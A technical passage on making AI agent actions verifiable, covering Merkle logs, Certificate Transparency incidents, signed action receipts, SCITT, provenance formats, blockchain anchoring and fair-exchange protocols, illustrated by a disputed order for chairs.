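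Crosby and Wallach offer a partial solution, Merkle aggregation. Each entry gets a label, each pair of hashes gets a label that combines the two below it, and the hashes also cover the labels. Suppose each entry's label is the value of an order or invoice, and each pair's label is the larger of the two below it. An auditor asks for everything above £10,000. In the seven-entry log, the label above entries 5, 6 and 7 is £500, so the firm can leave out that whole branch and the auditor still knows that it contains nothing relevant. The firm must open the other branch, which contains the chair order and the invoice. Merkle aggregation also lets a logger delete old entries and prove that it deleted only those it was allowed to.

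The parties must choose the labels when they set up the log, and someone has to check that the logger applies them correctly. If the log labels messages by type, the owner could ask for every correction in the log and be sure that none was left out, but the list won't include a correction that the firm's overloaded server dropped before logging it. The purchasing agent can guard against this by asking for an inclusion proof whenever it sends a message. If no proof arrives, the agent can send the correction again or warn the owner before the chairs ship.

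## Certificate Transparency as a model for public agent logs

In the chair order, the owner needs someone other than the sourcing firm to have kept the firm's old tree heads. Outsiders already do this routinely for Certificate Transparency, the web's system of public Merkle-tree logs of website certificates. Chrome has required certificate authorities to log all new public certificates since 2018, so the system has had years of use at very large scale. It is the obvious model for a public log of what agents do.

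### Why the web needed public logs

When a browser connects to the furniture supplier's website, it has to know that the site's public key belongs to the supplier. A certificate links the key to the site's name, and a company called a certificate authority (CA) signs it after checking that the applicant controls the name. Browsers trust many CAs, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. A careless or dishonest CA can therefore give an impostor a certificate for the supplier's site, even if the supplier has never dealt with that CA.

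In 2011, intruders hacked the Dutch CA DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. This attack motivated Certificate Transparency, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Browsers accept such certificates because their signatures are valid. The site's real owner may never see the false certificate, because the impostor shows it only to victims. Certificate Transparency doesn't stop a CA from issuing a false certificate, but it gives the owner a place to find it.

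### One certificate from start to finish

Suppose the supplier needs a new certificate for its site, chairs.example.

1. **Submission.** The CA checks that the supplier controls the name. It then sends several logs a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a mark that makes browsers reject it.
2. **Promise.** Each log operator returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. The CA puts these promises into the final certificate and gives it to the supplier.
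3. **Merging.** Each operator adds the entry to its Merkle tree and signs a new tree head.
4. **The browser's check.** When a customer visits the site, the browser checks the CA's signature and the promises. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs promises from two logs, and a longer one needs three. At least two different operators must have signed them.
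5. **The monitor's search.** Monitors download every entry in the logs. If one of them finds a certificate for chairs.example, it alerts the supplier, who knows whether it asked for one. If it didn't, it can ask the CA to revoke the certificate and browser makers to block it.

If a CA skips the logs, browsers reject its certificates and its customers' websites don't load. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring service Cert Spotter, reported on agwa.name that 16 CAs had recently made logging mistakes, and that some or all of the main browsers rejected the resulting certificates.

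However, the browser checks only that the operators promised to add the certificate. It doesn't request an inclusion proof, although the proof would be small. In April 2026, a tree head from one of Cloudflare's logs covered 3,061,461,920 entries. An inclusion proof for a log of that size needs at most 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes. But fetching a proof during each visit would slow the connection and reveal to the log operator which site the customer was visiting.

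The system therefore divides trust among several parties instead of removing it:

| Who trusts | Whom | To do what | Who might notice a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The browser | The CA | Check who controls the site's name | The site's owner, with a monitor's help |
| The browser | The log operators | Add every certificate they promised to add | Browser makers and other auditors |
| The site's owner | The monitor | Report every certificate for the site | Perhaps nobody, unless the owner uses a second monitor |
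| The customer | The browser maker | Choose which CAs and logs to accept | Researchers and rival browser makers |

Browser makers hold most of the power. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets the Chrome team remove any log at any time and for any reason.

### Two versions of one log

A dishonest log operator could sign a promise to log an impostor's certificate and never add it to the tree. Browsers could prevent this by demanding inclusion proofs, but the operator could still show browsers a tree that contains the certificate and show everyone else a tree that doesn't.

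A log operator could keep two trees. The tree it shows the customer contains the impostor's certificate for chairs.example, and the tree it shows the supplier doesn't. The customer pays the impostor, while the real supplier searches the log and finds nothing wrong. Any inclusion and consistency proofs they request will be valid, because each tree is well formed and only grows. This is called equivocation, or a split view, and neither victim can detect it alone. But if they compare tree heads for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, and anyone can verify that the operator's key signed both.

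One of the three main ways to bring conflicting tree heads together is gossip, in which browsers, websites and monitors would pass on the tree heads they have seen. Browsers never adopted it, partly because the exchanged data can reveal which sites a person has visited.

Chrome instead uses browser-side auditing. Google checks whether the logs contain a sample of the certificates that browsers encounter. If one is missing from Google's copy of a log, either the operator broke its promise to include the certificate or it is showing Google a different tree. Hardenize, a security company, explains that this auditing let Google drop a rule that every certificate needed a promise from one of Google's own logs. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) lists the auditing as one source of incident reports, alongside a separate program that checks the logs' consistency in near real time. Browser-side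 auditing works well as long as people are willing to rely on Google to make the comparison.

The third method uses witnesses that countersign tree heads. A witness stores the last tree head it signed and requires a consistency proof before it signs the next one, so an honest witness never signs two conflicting versions. If browsers required signatures from seven out of ten witnesses, two conflicting tree heads would need 14 signatures in total, and at least four witnesses would have to sign both. Some logs of software releases already use witnesses, but Chrome's policy for certificate logs doesn't require them.

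### The certificates that nobody noticed

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. 1.1.1.1 is the address of Cloudflare's public DNS resolver, which translates website names into network addresses for millions of devices. An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have posed as the resolver to any device that trusted Fina and whose traffic the attacker could intercept. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but the default lists of Chrome, Android, Apple and Mozilla did not.

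| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 February 2024 | Fina issues the first certificate and revokes it 33 minutes later |
| 26 August 2025 | Fina issues the twelfth |
| 1 September 2025 | Somebody raises the matter on Hacker News, a discussion site |
| 2 September, 04:50 | A report reaches Cloudflare's vulnerability programme, where staff misjudge it |
| 3 September, 02:35 | Staff misjudge a second report |
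| 3 September, 10:59 | Cloudflare's team picks up a report from a public mailing list |
| 3 September, 21:27 | Microsoft says it is blocking the certificates identified so far |
| 4 September, 06:33 | Fina finishes revoking the last three |

The logs worked as intended. Fina had submitted the certificates to them, so anyone could have found the first one more than 18 months before anyone raised the alarm. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid, and by the next day other people in the same discussion had found several for internal network addresses and one for 2.2.2.2, which is assigned to Oracle.

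The failure was in the monitoring. Cloudflare runs logs and a monitor that warns its customers about false certificates, but it admits to three mistakes. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses such as 1.1.1.1. It hadn't built good enough filters, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand. It also hadn't turned on alerts for all of its own domains, because the alerts were so noisy. If a company with this much expertise can miss twelve certificates for one of its best-known addresses, a shop owner is unlikely to do better with a feed of everything her agents do.

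Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require proof of logging, but most DNS software doesn't, so the certificates would have worked there even if Fina had never logged them. Many of the programming libraries that agents use to fetch web pages don't require it either. DigiCert, another CA, explains that Chrome's rules required CAs to log every website certificate by 15 June 2026, even those not meant for browsers. But those rules apply only to CAs that Chrome trusts, which didn't include Fina.

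The logs also couldn't show whether Fina had issued the certificates through carelessness or something worse, only that its key had signed them. Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing, that someone had entered the wrong addresses, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare found no sign of misuse but couldn't verify that the keys had been destroyed.

### When the log itself breaks

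At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter raised an alarm about a log called Yeti 2022. Cert Spotter had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and calculated a root hash that didn't match the one in the operator's signed tree head. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) traces the problem to entry 65,562,066. A single bit of that entry's hash had flipped before the operator signed the tree head, probably because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray.

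The operator couldn't repair the log without either finding a certificate that matched the damaged hash, which is infeasible, or signing a second root for the same number of entries, which would have looked exactly like equivocation. The log became read-only, and browsers prepared to stop relying on it. No website stopped working, because certificates also carried promises from other logs, and browsers still gave some weight to promises that Yeti 2022 had signed before it failed.

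An agent log with a single operator would have no such backup. If one bit flipped in the entry for the chair order, the sourcing firm could no longer prove that its log had contained the correct entry, and the supplier would suspect that someone had edited it. Firms that expect to rely on a log in a dispute should therefore submit important entries to at least two logs.

In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases, the operator promised to add certificates and never did. In four, the operator accidentally signed inconsistent tree heads. One operator reused a real log's key for a test log, another connected a test log to live data and ruined two logs, and a third botched a recovery. So although two conflicting signed tree heads are the strongest evidence these logs can produce,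 they don't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

### Static logs

The original logs follow RFC 6962, a 2013 standard, and usually keep their entries in a database that answers each request separately. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) explains why the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt gave up on this design. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013. The annual cloud bill for its logs was approaching seven figures, and each six-month section of a log took up 7 to 10 terabytes. Monitors that tried to download everything could overload the database, and the limits that operators set to prevent this slowed the monitors.

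The merge delay also caused problems. An RFC 6962 log typically has 24 hours to add a certificate after promising to do so, and an overloaded database can miss the deadline or lose the entry. In *DigiCert working to address log issues*, Blevins (2025) reported that one of DigiCert's logs appeared to have lost entries after its database became overloaded, and recommended retiring the log.

Static logs store the tree as ordinary files, called tiles, each of which holds up to 256 hashes or certificates. A full tile never changes, so any web server or cache can serve it, and clients calculate the proofs themselves. The usual software also adds each certificate to the tree before it returns the promise to include it, so the promise is already fulfilled when the log makes it. Apple and Google limit static logs to a merge delay of one minute. McPherrin, in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight*, cites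 an estimate of about $10,000 a year for a static log that runs on a single server.

Lower costs matter for agent logs because few independent operators will run a log that costs a million dollars a year. The new design doesn't prevent software bugs, though. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) describes a static log in which a bug put wrong data in two entries. The operator retired the log about two weeks after launching its series.

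Chrome began accepting static logs in 2025. At first it also required each certificate to have a promise from an RFC 6962 log, but it has since dropped that condition. Let's Encrypt stopped writing to its RFC 6962 logs at the end of November 2025. *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard* (Valsorda, 2026) found in April that other large CAs still relied mostly on such logs, and a reply in the same discussion noted that Apple still required a promise from one. In late 2026, both kinds of log are in use. Merkle Tree Certificates will make logging part of issuing a certificate. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (Google, 2026) expects them very early in 2027, and *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's rules for them include three cosignatures.

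### Would this work for agents?

A public agent log could copy the design closely. The sourcing agent's harness would submit the order for 500 chairs to two logs and attach the logs' promises to the order. The supplier's sales agent would refuse an order without them. The owner's monitor would search the logs for her shop's name, find an order for £20,000 and warn her within minutes, before the chairs shipped. Whether this would work depends on five conditions that certificates meet but agent actions often don't.

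A site shows its certificate to every visitor, so logging it reveals little, although the logs do expose some internal names that firms would prefer to hide. Most agent actions, however, are private. The supplier doesn't want competitors to see its prices, and nobody wants their agent's emails in a public log. The parties could publish only hashes, but then a monitor couldn't search for the shop's name or see that an order was too large. Privacy also makes equivocation easier. Many monitors read the certificate logs, but if only the owner and the supplier could read the sourcing firm's log, the firm could show the owner a tree with an instruction for 50 chairs and the supplier a tree with one for 500. The two would have to compare their trees, or rely on a witness, to discover the difference.

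Certificates are also uniform. Each has the site's name in a standard field, so a short program can search billions of them. Payments and purchase orders are nearly as uniform because businesses already use standard forms for them, but email negotiations and changes to a program's code are not. General-purpose transparency services accept signed statements of any kind, but recognising that something is wrong with an entry is much harder than accepting it.

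The harmed party also has to be able to find the entry. The supplier knows its own site's name and which certificates it ordered, so it can recognise a false one. The shop owner can do much the same if every entry names the principal in a standard way. But the sourcing firm could log the order under its own name, and her search would miss it. People outside the transaction are worse off. If an agent leaks a customer's address, the customer doesn't know which agent did it or what to search for.

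Late detection may also prevent less harm with agent actions than with certificates. A false certificate may remain usable for months, so finding it after a week still prevents some of the harm. A payment or a deleted file may be impossible to recover within seconds, and a log entry found after that is useful only as evidence.

The last condition, that somebody refuses unlogged entries, is the hardest to meet. A handful of browser makers stand between almost every website and its visitors, and they lose little by rejecting a bad certificate. No single kind of company has that position for agents:

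| Agent action | Who could refuse it if unlogged | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The bank or card network | It sees the amount, but often not what the principal agreed to buy |
| Purchase order | The supplier | It loses a sale each time it refuses |
| Email | The recipient's mail provider | It can't reliably tell an agent's email from a person's |
| Request to an online service | The service | Customers may move to a less strict rival |
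| Change to files on the firm's own machine | Nobody outside the firm | The firm would have to police itself |

Banks and card networks are the most promising candidates for enforcing logging. There are fairly few of them, they already refuse suspicious payments, and they often bear part of the loss from fraud. They could demand proof of logging only for agent payments above a certain amount, which would limit the number of log entries.

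Whoever enforces the rule must also maintain a list of acceptable logs, test them and remove those that fail. Chrome receives a new list every day and stops enforcing the rule if its copy is more than 70 days old. Agent developers can't rely on this list, because Google tells other apps not to fetch it and promises to keep serving a frozen version only until at least July 2027. An agent log would also need rules about who may submit entries, because anyone can start a thousand agents. Certificate logs avoid spam by accepting only certificates from recognised CAs.

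Certificate Transparency fits agents' credentials better than their actions. An entry recording that a key may order for the shop, up to £2,000, has a standard form and changes rarely. The shop would have to publish its spending limit, but not its orders. If an impostor registered another key in the shop's name, the owner could find the entry and revoke the key, and a supplier could refuse orders from unregistered keys. In the chair order, the sales agent could have looked up the limit and rejected the order for £20,000, provided the order named the shop as the buyer.

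## Signed action receipts and provenance formats

So far the chair order has appeared in logs as a bare number such as 50040. A real entry has to identify the agent, the action and its result in a form that other firms' software can check. An action receipt is a signed record of one action by one agent. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, proposes a small format for it, in which the sourcing firm's harness might record the order like this:

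```
{
  "step_id": "2",
  "action_id": "place_order",
  "params": {
    "arguments_hash": "85",
    "policy": "allowed: under 50,000 pounds",
    "result_hash": "18"
  },
  "success": true,
  "ts_ms": 1796133900000,
  "actor": {"agent": "sourcing-agent", "user": "shop-owner"},
  "prev_hash": "93",
  "public_key": "(the firm's public key)",
  "signature": "(the firm's signature)"
}
```

The hashes come from the toy function that divides by 97. The arguments are the order for 500 chairs at £40 (50040), and the result is the supplier's invoice for £20,000. The time is in milliseconds since the start of 1970, and works out as 14:05 UTC on 1 December 2026. Leaving out any field would make a different point harder to settle:

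| Missing field | What the receipt could no longer help to show |
|---|---|
| Step number | Which action a later complaint or correction refers to |
| Action | Whether the agent placed an order or only asked for a quote |
| Hash of the arguments | Whether the order was for 50 chairs or 500 |
| Success and hash of the result | Whether the order went through, and what came back |
| Policy decision | Whether the firm checked the order against any rule |
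| Time | When the agent acted, at least by the firm's own clock |
| Agent and user | Which agent acted, and for which customer |
| Previous hash | Whether somebody removed or reordered earlier receipts |
| Public key | Which key to check the signature with |
| Signature | Whether the firm ever committed itself to this account |

Hashing the arguments keeps prices out of the receipt, but then someone has to store the order itself. Otherwise, the owner can only guess what the order was and check whether the guess produces the hash in the receipt. For example, an order for 50 chairs at £40 hashes to 93, and an order for 500 at the same price hashes to 85.

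The policy entry means the order was within the sourcing firm's own limit of £50,000, not the owner's £2,000. The firm also entered the owner's name itself. Sahu therefore treats such names as attribution rather than authentication. Proving that the owner gave permission requires a grant she signed.

"Success" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the order left the sourcing firm or that the supplier accepted it. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format that distinguishes an attempt from an observed result. The signature commits only the sourcing firm, although *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) adds an optional second signature from the caller.

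### Why the same data must always give the same bytes

Hashes and signatures depend on the exact bytes of a record. If the sourcing firm writes the quantity first, it hashes 50040 and gets 85. If the supplier writes the price first, it hashes 40500 and gets 51. Their hashes don't match, even though the two firms agree on the quantity and price.

Most formats for agent records use JSON, a text format that lets programs put fields in any order, add spaces, and write the same number as 40 or 40.0. A canonical encoding allows only one way to write each record. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) uses an existing standard, RFC 8785. Sahu instead fixes the order of the main fields and sorts the ones inside "params". Programs also write fractions differently, so Sahu recommends whole numbers of a small unit, such as 2,000,000 pence for £20,000.

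A checker that is too lenient causes the opposite problem. If the supplier's software dropped everything after the decimal point before checking a signature, a signature on an order at £40 a chair would also be accepted for an order at £40.90.

The two formats also link their records differently. Sahu's format hashes the previous line exactly as the firm stored it, so the link works even if two programs disagree about canonical encoding. But one extra space in an old line breaks the chain. Sharif's format hashes a freshly encoded copy of the previous record, so extra spaces don't break the chain, but every program must implement RFC 8785 identically.

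### Two proposals from 2026

Both formats are individual drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, which expires within six months and carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. The IETF's page for Sharif's draft lists no publication stream. A firm that adopts either format is therefore following one author's proposal, not a standard. Sahu cites seven other drafts that propose similar records, so software built for one firm's receipts may be unable to read another's.

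| | Sahu | Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | Seven, plus the previous hash after the first receipt | Twelve |
| Agent's identity | Optional | Required, with the software version |
| Arguments | Any data, though hashes are preferable | Hashes only |
| Whether the record came before or after the action | No field for this | Required |
| Signature | Required (Ed25519) | Optional (ECDSA P-256) |
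| End of a log | No closing record | Recommended closing record |

The most important difference is the signature. An unsigned log in Sharif's format is only a hash chain, which the firm that produced it can rebuild after changing an entry. Sharif's worked example, a £500 payment logged in six records, has no signatures. It also doesn't identify the payee, because the format permits only a hash of the payment's details.

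Sahu requires a signature on every receipt. A checker confirms that each line is readable and has the required fields, rebuilds the signed bytes, and checks the signature and the previous hash. It then compares the public key with a copy obtained from outside the log. Without that last step, an impostor could sign an entire log with their own key and pass the check. In a test case, Sahu changes the user's name in the first of two receipts from "alice" to "mallory". The checker reports a bad signature on the first line and a broken chain on the second.

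Sharif's format is better at recording when a firm checked its policy. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it requires a record of the decision before any payment, message or delegation, and another record of the outcome afterwards. But whoever writes the record also fills in the field that gives this timing. If the sourcing firm wrote a record an hour after the order and marked it "before", the chain would still pass. An outside timestamp might expose the lie, but it is optional.

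Sharif also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records for better-verified agents, because it has no incentive to alter them. This holds if an independent company runs the gateway, but if the sourcing firm runs it, the firm still has the £20,000 incentive to alter the records.

Neither format fully solves truncation. Sahu's format has no closing record. Sharif's has one, but Sharif also recommends that monitoring software add a substitute after a crash, so a truncated log could look like the log of a crashed agent. Both formats use elliptic-curve signatures, which may not stay secure, although Sahu's allows a second signature with another algorithm.

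### SCITT and what registration proves

The firm that writes an action receipt can be the only one that holds it. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) adds an outside log. The IETF published the design in June 2026 as RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026). Unlike the two drafts, it is an IETF-approved proposed standard. It generalises Certificate Transparency to signed statements of any kind, though its main examples concern software.

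For the chair order, it would work as follows:

1. The sourcing firm signs a statement, which could be its action receipt for the 500 chairs. The signature also covers the firm's name and a subject, such as an order number.
2. The firm sends the signed statement to a transparency service, which runs the log.
3. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, which is its set of rules for admitting statements. One rule might be that every order must name the buyer.
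4. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a log receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains it.
5. The firm attaches the log receipt to the order, and the supplier checks both without contacting the service.

*CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) defines the format of the log receipt. This receipt is stronger than the promise an older certificate log gives, because the service must add the statement to the log before it releases the receipt.

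The service must also put its registration policy in the log, so auditors can later see which rules applied to the chair order. But it doesn't need to read the statements. As Birkholz and colleagues explain, an issuer can encrypt a statement or submit only a hash. This keeps the supplier's prices private but prevents the service from checking the number of chairs.

*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), another individual draft, applies the design to agents. The agent's operator signs the records, and an independent custodian runs the log. The registration policy covers the hash chain, the order of events and gaps in the sequence.

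Birkholz and colleagues state that registration proves only that the issuer produced a statement, which may be false by accident or on purpose. If the purchasing agent asked for 50 chairs and the sourcing firm registers an instruction for 500, the firm will still get a valid log receipt. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) reflects this limit by describing a receipt as showing what an agent "was recorded as doing".

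An issuer can also register some statements and withhold others. Birkholz and colleagues advise against accepting any statement without a log receipt. This helps the supplier, which can refuse an unregistered order, but not the owner if the sourcing firm withholds a record of her correction. The log's sequence can also differ from the sequence in which people signed the statements, so if the owner's cancellation and the order crossed, their positions in the log don't prove which came first.

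### Older formats for data, software and media

Other fields already had formats for recording where something came from. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them by what they record.

PROV, a 2013 recommendation from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes history in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the chair order, the entities are the instruction, the order and the invoice. The activities are passing on the job and placing the order, and the agents are the people, firms and programs involved. PROV can also record that one agent acted for another, so it describes delegation chains well. But it is a vocabulary and doesn't protect what people write in it. The sourcing firm could produce a valid PROV record in which the owner asked for 500 chairs, even if the owner didn't.

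The in-toto framework is meant to secure the steps of building software. A project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs hashes of the files that went in and came out. Suppose the purchasing agent signs an instruction for 50 chairs as its output, and the sourcing agent signs the same instruction as its input and an order for 500 as its output. The extra zero must have appeared in the sourcing agent's step. PROV alone can't prove this, but in-toto requires somebody to plan the steps in advance, and agents often choose theirs as they go. The hashes also wouldn't show that 500 was a mistake, because build steps are supposed to change files.

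With C2PA, a photo, video or other media file carries signed statements about how it was made and edited. This would be useful if the owner accused the supplier of doctoring its catalogue photo of the chairs. It would be little help in a dispute about quantity, where the evidence is a series of messages between programs.

### What a blockchain adds

Agent Flight Recorder, the system from Bindschaedler and colleagues that used a blockchain to detect a second version of a log, keeps more detail about each action than the draft receipts require. Each record has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the action the software carried out, its effects, the sources the agent used, the versions of the code, and the request from any delegating agent.

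Recording the proposed action separately from the one carried out is especially useful. If the sourcing agent's model proposed 50 chairs and the software ordered 500, the fault lies in the software. If the model proposed 500, the parties should look at the model and its instructions. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

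Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated logs and looked for the policy check on a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, so real investigations will be messier. They also timed the recorder on five real runs of a coding agent, but those runs contained no delegations or approvals, so the fields for recording them were tested only on simulated data.

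Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The extra overhead is negligible for an agent that places orders over a network.

The recorder also publishes a 32-byte hash for each batch of records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and that is very hard to rewrite. This is called anchoring. An intruder can still rewrite records from the current batch, so smaller batches are safer but cost more. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and estimated the fees for 100,000 records, assuming one record per second:

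| Records per batch | Time between anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $688.50 | $0.23 |

Fees and currency prices change, but the cheaper network is affordable even with small batches.

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that anchoring is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed in advance on a log or time-stamping authority to trust. The chair order is such a case, but anchoring has a limited advantage there because it also needs an advance arrangement. A checker has to know which blockchain account belongs to the sourcing firm's recorder, so the firm must publish its account before the dispute. Otherwise, it could use two recorders with separate accounts to anchor two versions of its log, just as it could have two versions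 time-stamped. An ordinary timestamp from a well-known authority might convince a judge just as well, but the researchers didn't test this.

Anchoring also doesn't keep the records available. If the sourcing firm deletes its log and nobody has a copy, the blockchain proves that a log existed but not what was in it.

### Tying a claim to its evidence

A false statement from one agent to another can also lead to a bad order. Suppose the sourcing agent told the purchasing agent that the supplier sells these chairs only in lots of 500, and cited a price list. The sourcing firm's log might contain both the statement and a genuine price list without showing that the agent relied on that list. The firm could have copied the citation from another job.

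Hu and colleagues designed receipts to prevent this kind of substitution. Each receipt uses one hash to bind the exact words of the claim, the cited passage, the version of the source, and the agent's recorded steps up to its answer. The researchers tried 1,280 times to replace one of these parts with a part from elsewhere, and their checker caught 1,275 of the attempts.

When the researchers moved a claim from one receipt to another, the combined receipt caught 99% of the swaps. A citation and a log kept side by side caught only 18%, or 23% with a shared run number. Creating, checking and later rechecking a receipt took about 2 milliseconds in total.

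These checks don't show whether the passage supports the claim. In a separate test, the checker rejected all 144 receipts with corrupted contents but accepted all 16 that attached an unsupported claim to a passage with similar wording. For example, a price list that offers "a discount on lots of 500" has wording similar to the sourcing agent's claim, but it doesn't show that the supplier refuses smaller orders.

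Judging whether a passage supports a claim takes a separate evaluator, which can also be wrong. On 384 claim-passage pairs that people had labelled, a simple word comparison accepted 32% of the unsupported claims. An evaluator that also looked for conflicts between the claim and the passage accepted 7%.

The design also assumes the recording software captures the run accurately. If the sourcing firm controls that software, it can record a price list that never existed and issue a valid receipt for it. The owner would need the supplier's own copy of its price list to show that the record is false.

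## Evidence that both parties hold

Suppose the purchasing agent notices the extra zero at 14:20, fifteen minutes after the order, and sends the supplier's sales agent a correction asking for 50 chairs, not 500. The supplier ships 500 anyway and says it received no correction. The supplier can prove who ordered the chairs because it has the order signed by the sourcing agent. The owner has only her own agent's signed copy of the correction, which shows that her agent wrote it but not that it arrived. To prove delivery, she needs a signature from the supplier or from whoever carried the message.

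### Proof of sending and proof of arrival

ISO/IEC's *IT security techniques* (2004), part of an international standard on non-repudiation, defines several kinds of evidence, most of them by the false denial they guard against. Five of them matter here:

| Kind | What it shows | Use in the chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender created the message and sent it | The supplier shows that the order for 500 came from the sourcing agent |
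| Receipt | The recipient received the message | The owner shows that her correction reached the sales agent |
| Delivery | The recipient received the message and recognised its content | The owner shows that the sales agent also took in the new quantity |
| Submission | A delivery service accepted the message for sending | The owner shows that her agent handed over the correction in time |
| Transport | A delivery service delivered the message to the recipient | The owner shows that the correction arrived, even if the supplier signs nothing |

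The supplier mainly needs evidence of origin, and the owner needs evidence of receipt or delivery. These needs reverse when the supplier replies. If the sales agent sends the confirmation "500 chairs, shipping Thursday", the supplier will want proof that the buyer's side received it and didn't object.

It is unclear what "recognised its content" means for software. If the supplier's harness signs for every incoming message automatically but never passes the correction to the language model, its signature proves receipt but not delivery. A signed reply that repeats the new quantity would be better evidence of delivery.

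The signature must also cover the message itself. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) points out that a receipt for certified paper mail doesn't certify what was in the envelope. If the sales agent signs only "message received", the supplier can claim that the message was a request for a catalogue.

### Why somebody has to go first

The sales agent can refuse to sign for the correction after reading it. If it has to sign first, the purchasing agent can take the signature and never send the correction. Contracts have the same problem. In *Fair Electronic Exchange with Invisible Trusted Parties*, Micali describes a seller who signs an offer for her house and hears nothing back. She doesn't know whether she can sell to someone else, because the buyer may produce a countersigned copy later. A clause that voids the offer after 24 hours doesn't help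 much, since the buyer can claim he returned the contract in time and she is hiding it.

A fair exchange protocol is meant to prevent this. In *Fair Exchange*, Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner give three requirements. If both parties follow the protocol and want the exchange, each gets the other's item. A party that follows the protocol always reaches a definite end, either success or cancellation. And if somebody cheats, no honest party loses anything valuable.

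Even and Yacobi proved in 1980 that two parties who distrust each other can't guarantee this by exchanging a fixed sequence of messages, and Pagnia and Gärtner returned to the problem in 1999. Suppose the supplier and the sourcing firm plan to exchange ten messages, and the seventh is the first to give either of them the other's complete signature. If the sourcing firm receives it, the firm can stop there, leaving the supplier without the firm's signature. The supplier can't already have that signature, because then an earlier message would have been the first. Adding more messages only changes when this happens.

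Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible without a process that every party trusts in advance, even in a network with known time limits.

As Even and colleagues explain, the 1980 proof assumes that a single message delivers the whole signature. Their protocol avoids this by releasing secrets one bit at a time. Each party holds many pairs of secrets, and the other party can enforce the contract once it knows both secrets in any one pair. The parties first send one secret from each pair, using a method that hides from the sender which one arrived. They then take turns revealing all the secrets, bit by bit. To send false bits without being caught, a cheat has to guess, for every pair, which secret the other party already has and can check. With 20 pairs, the chance of guessing right every time is about one in a million.

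If one party stops late in this protocol, the other can work out the missing bits with about twice as much computation. This assumes that both have similar computers, so a shop owner would be at a disadvantage against a firm with its own data centre. *Two Party Fair Exchange* describes another scheme that meets a definition of strong fairness without a third party, but most practical designs use one.

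### The Zhou–Gollmann protocol

The best-known design comes from Zhou and Gollmann (1996), in *A fair non-repudiation protocol*. It splits the message into an unreadable part, which goes to the recipient, and a key, which goes through a trusted third party. Suppose the correction is the number 5040, for 50 chairs at £40, and that encrypting it just means adding a secret key. (Real encryption is much stronger.)

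1. The purchasing agent picks a new key, 3718, and adds it to 5040. It sends the sales agent the result, 8758, with a label for this exchange and a signature that covers both.
2. The sales agent can't read 8758. It signs a receipt for 8758 and the label, and sends the receipt back.
3. The purchasing agent signs the key and the label, and sends them to the third party.
4. The third party signs the key, the label and the names of both agents, and publishes them in a public directory. The sales agent fetches this confirmation, subtracts 3718 from 8758 and reads 5040.
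5. The purchasing agent fetches the same confirmation and stores it with the receipt.

If the sales agent stops after the first step, it has neither signed anything nor read the correction. If the purchasing agent stops after the second step, its receipt proves nothing without the third party's confirmation. The fourth step simultaneously gives both agents what they still need.

To prove receipt, the owner gives a judge the correction, the encrypted number, the key, the label, the sales agent's receipt and the third party's confirmation. The judge checks both signatures and confirms that the key decrypts 8758 to the correction. To prove origin, the supplier gives the judge the same items, but with the purchasing agent's signature from the first step instead of the receipt.

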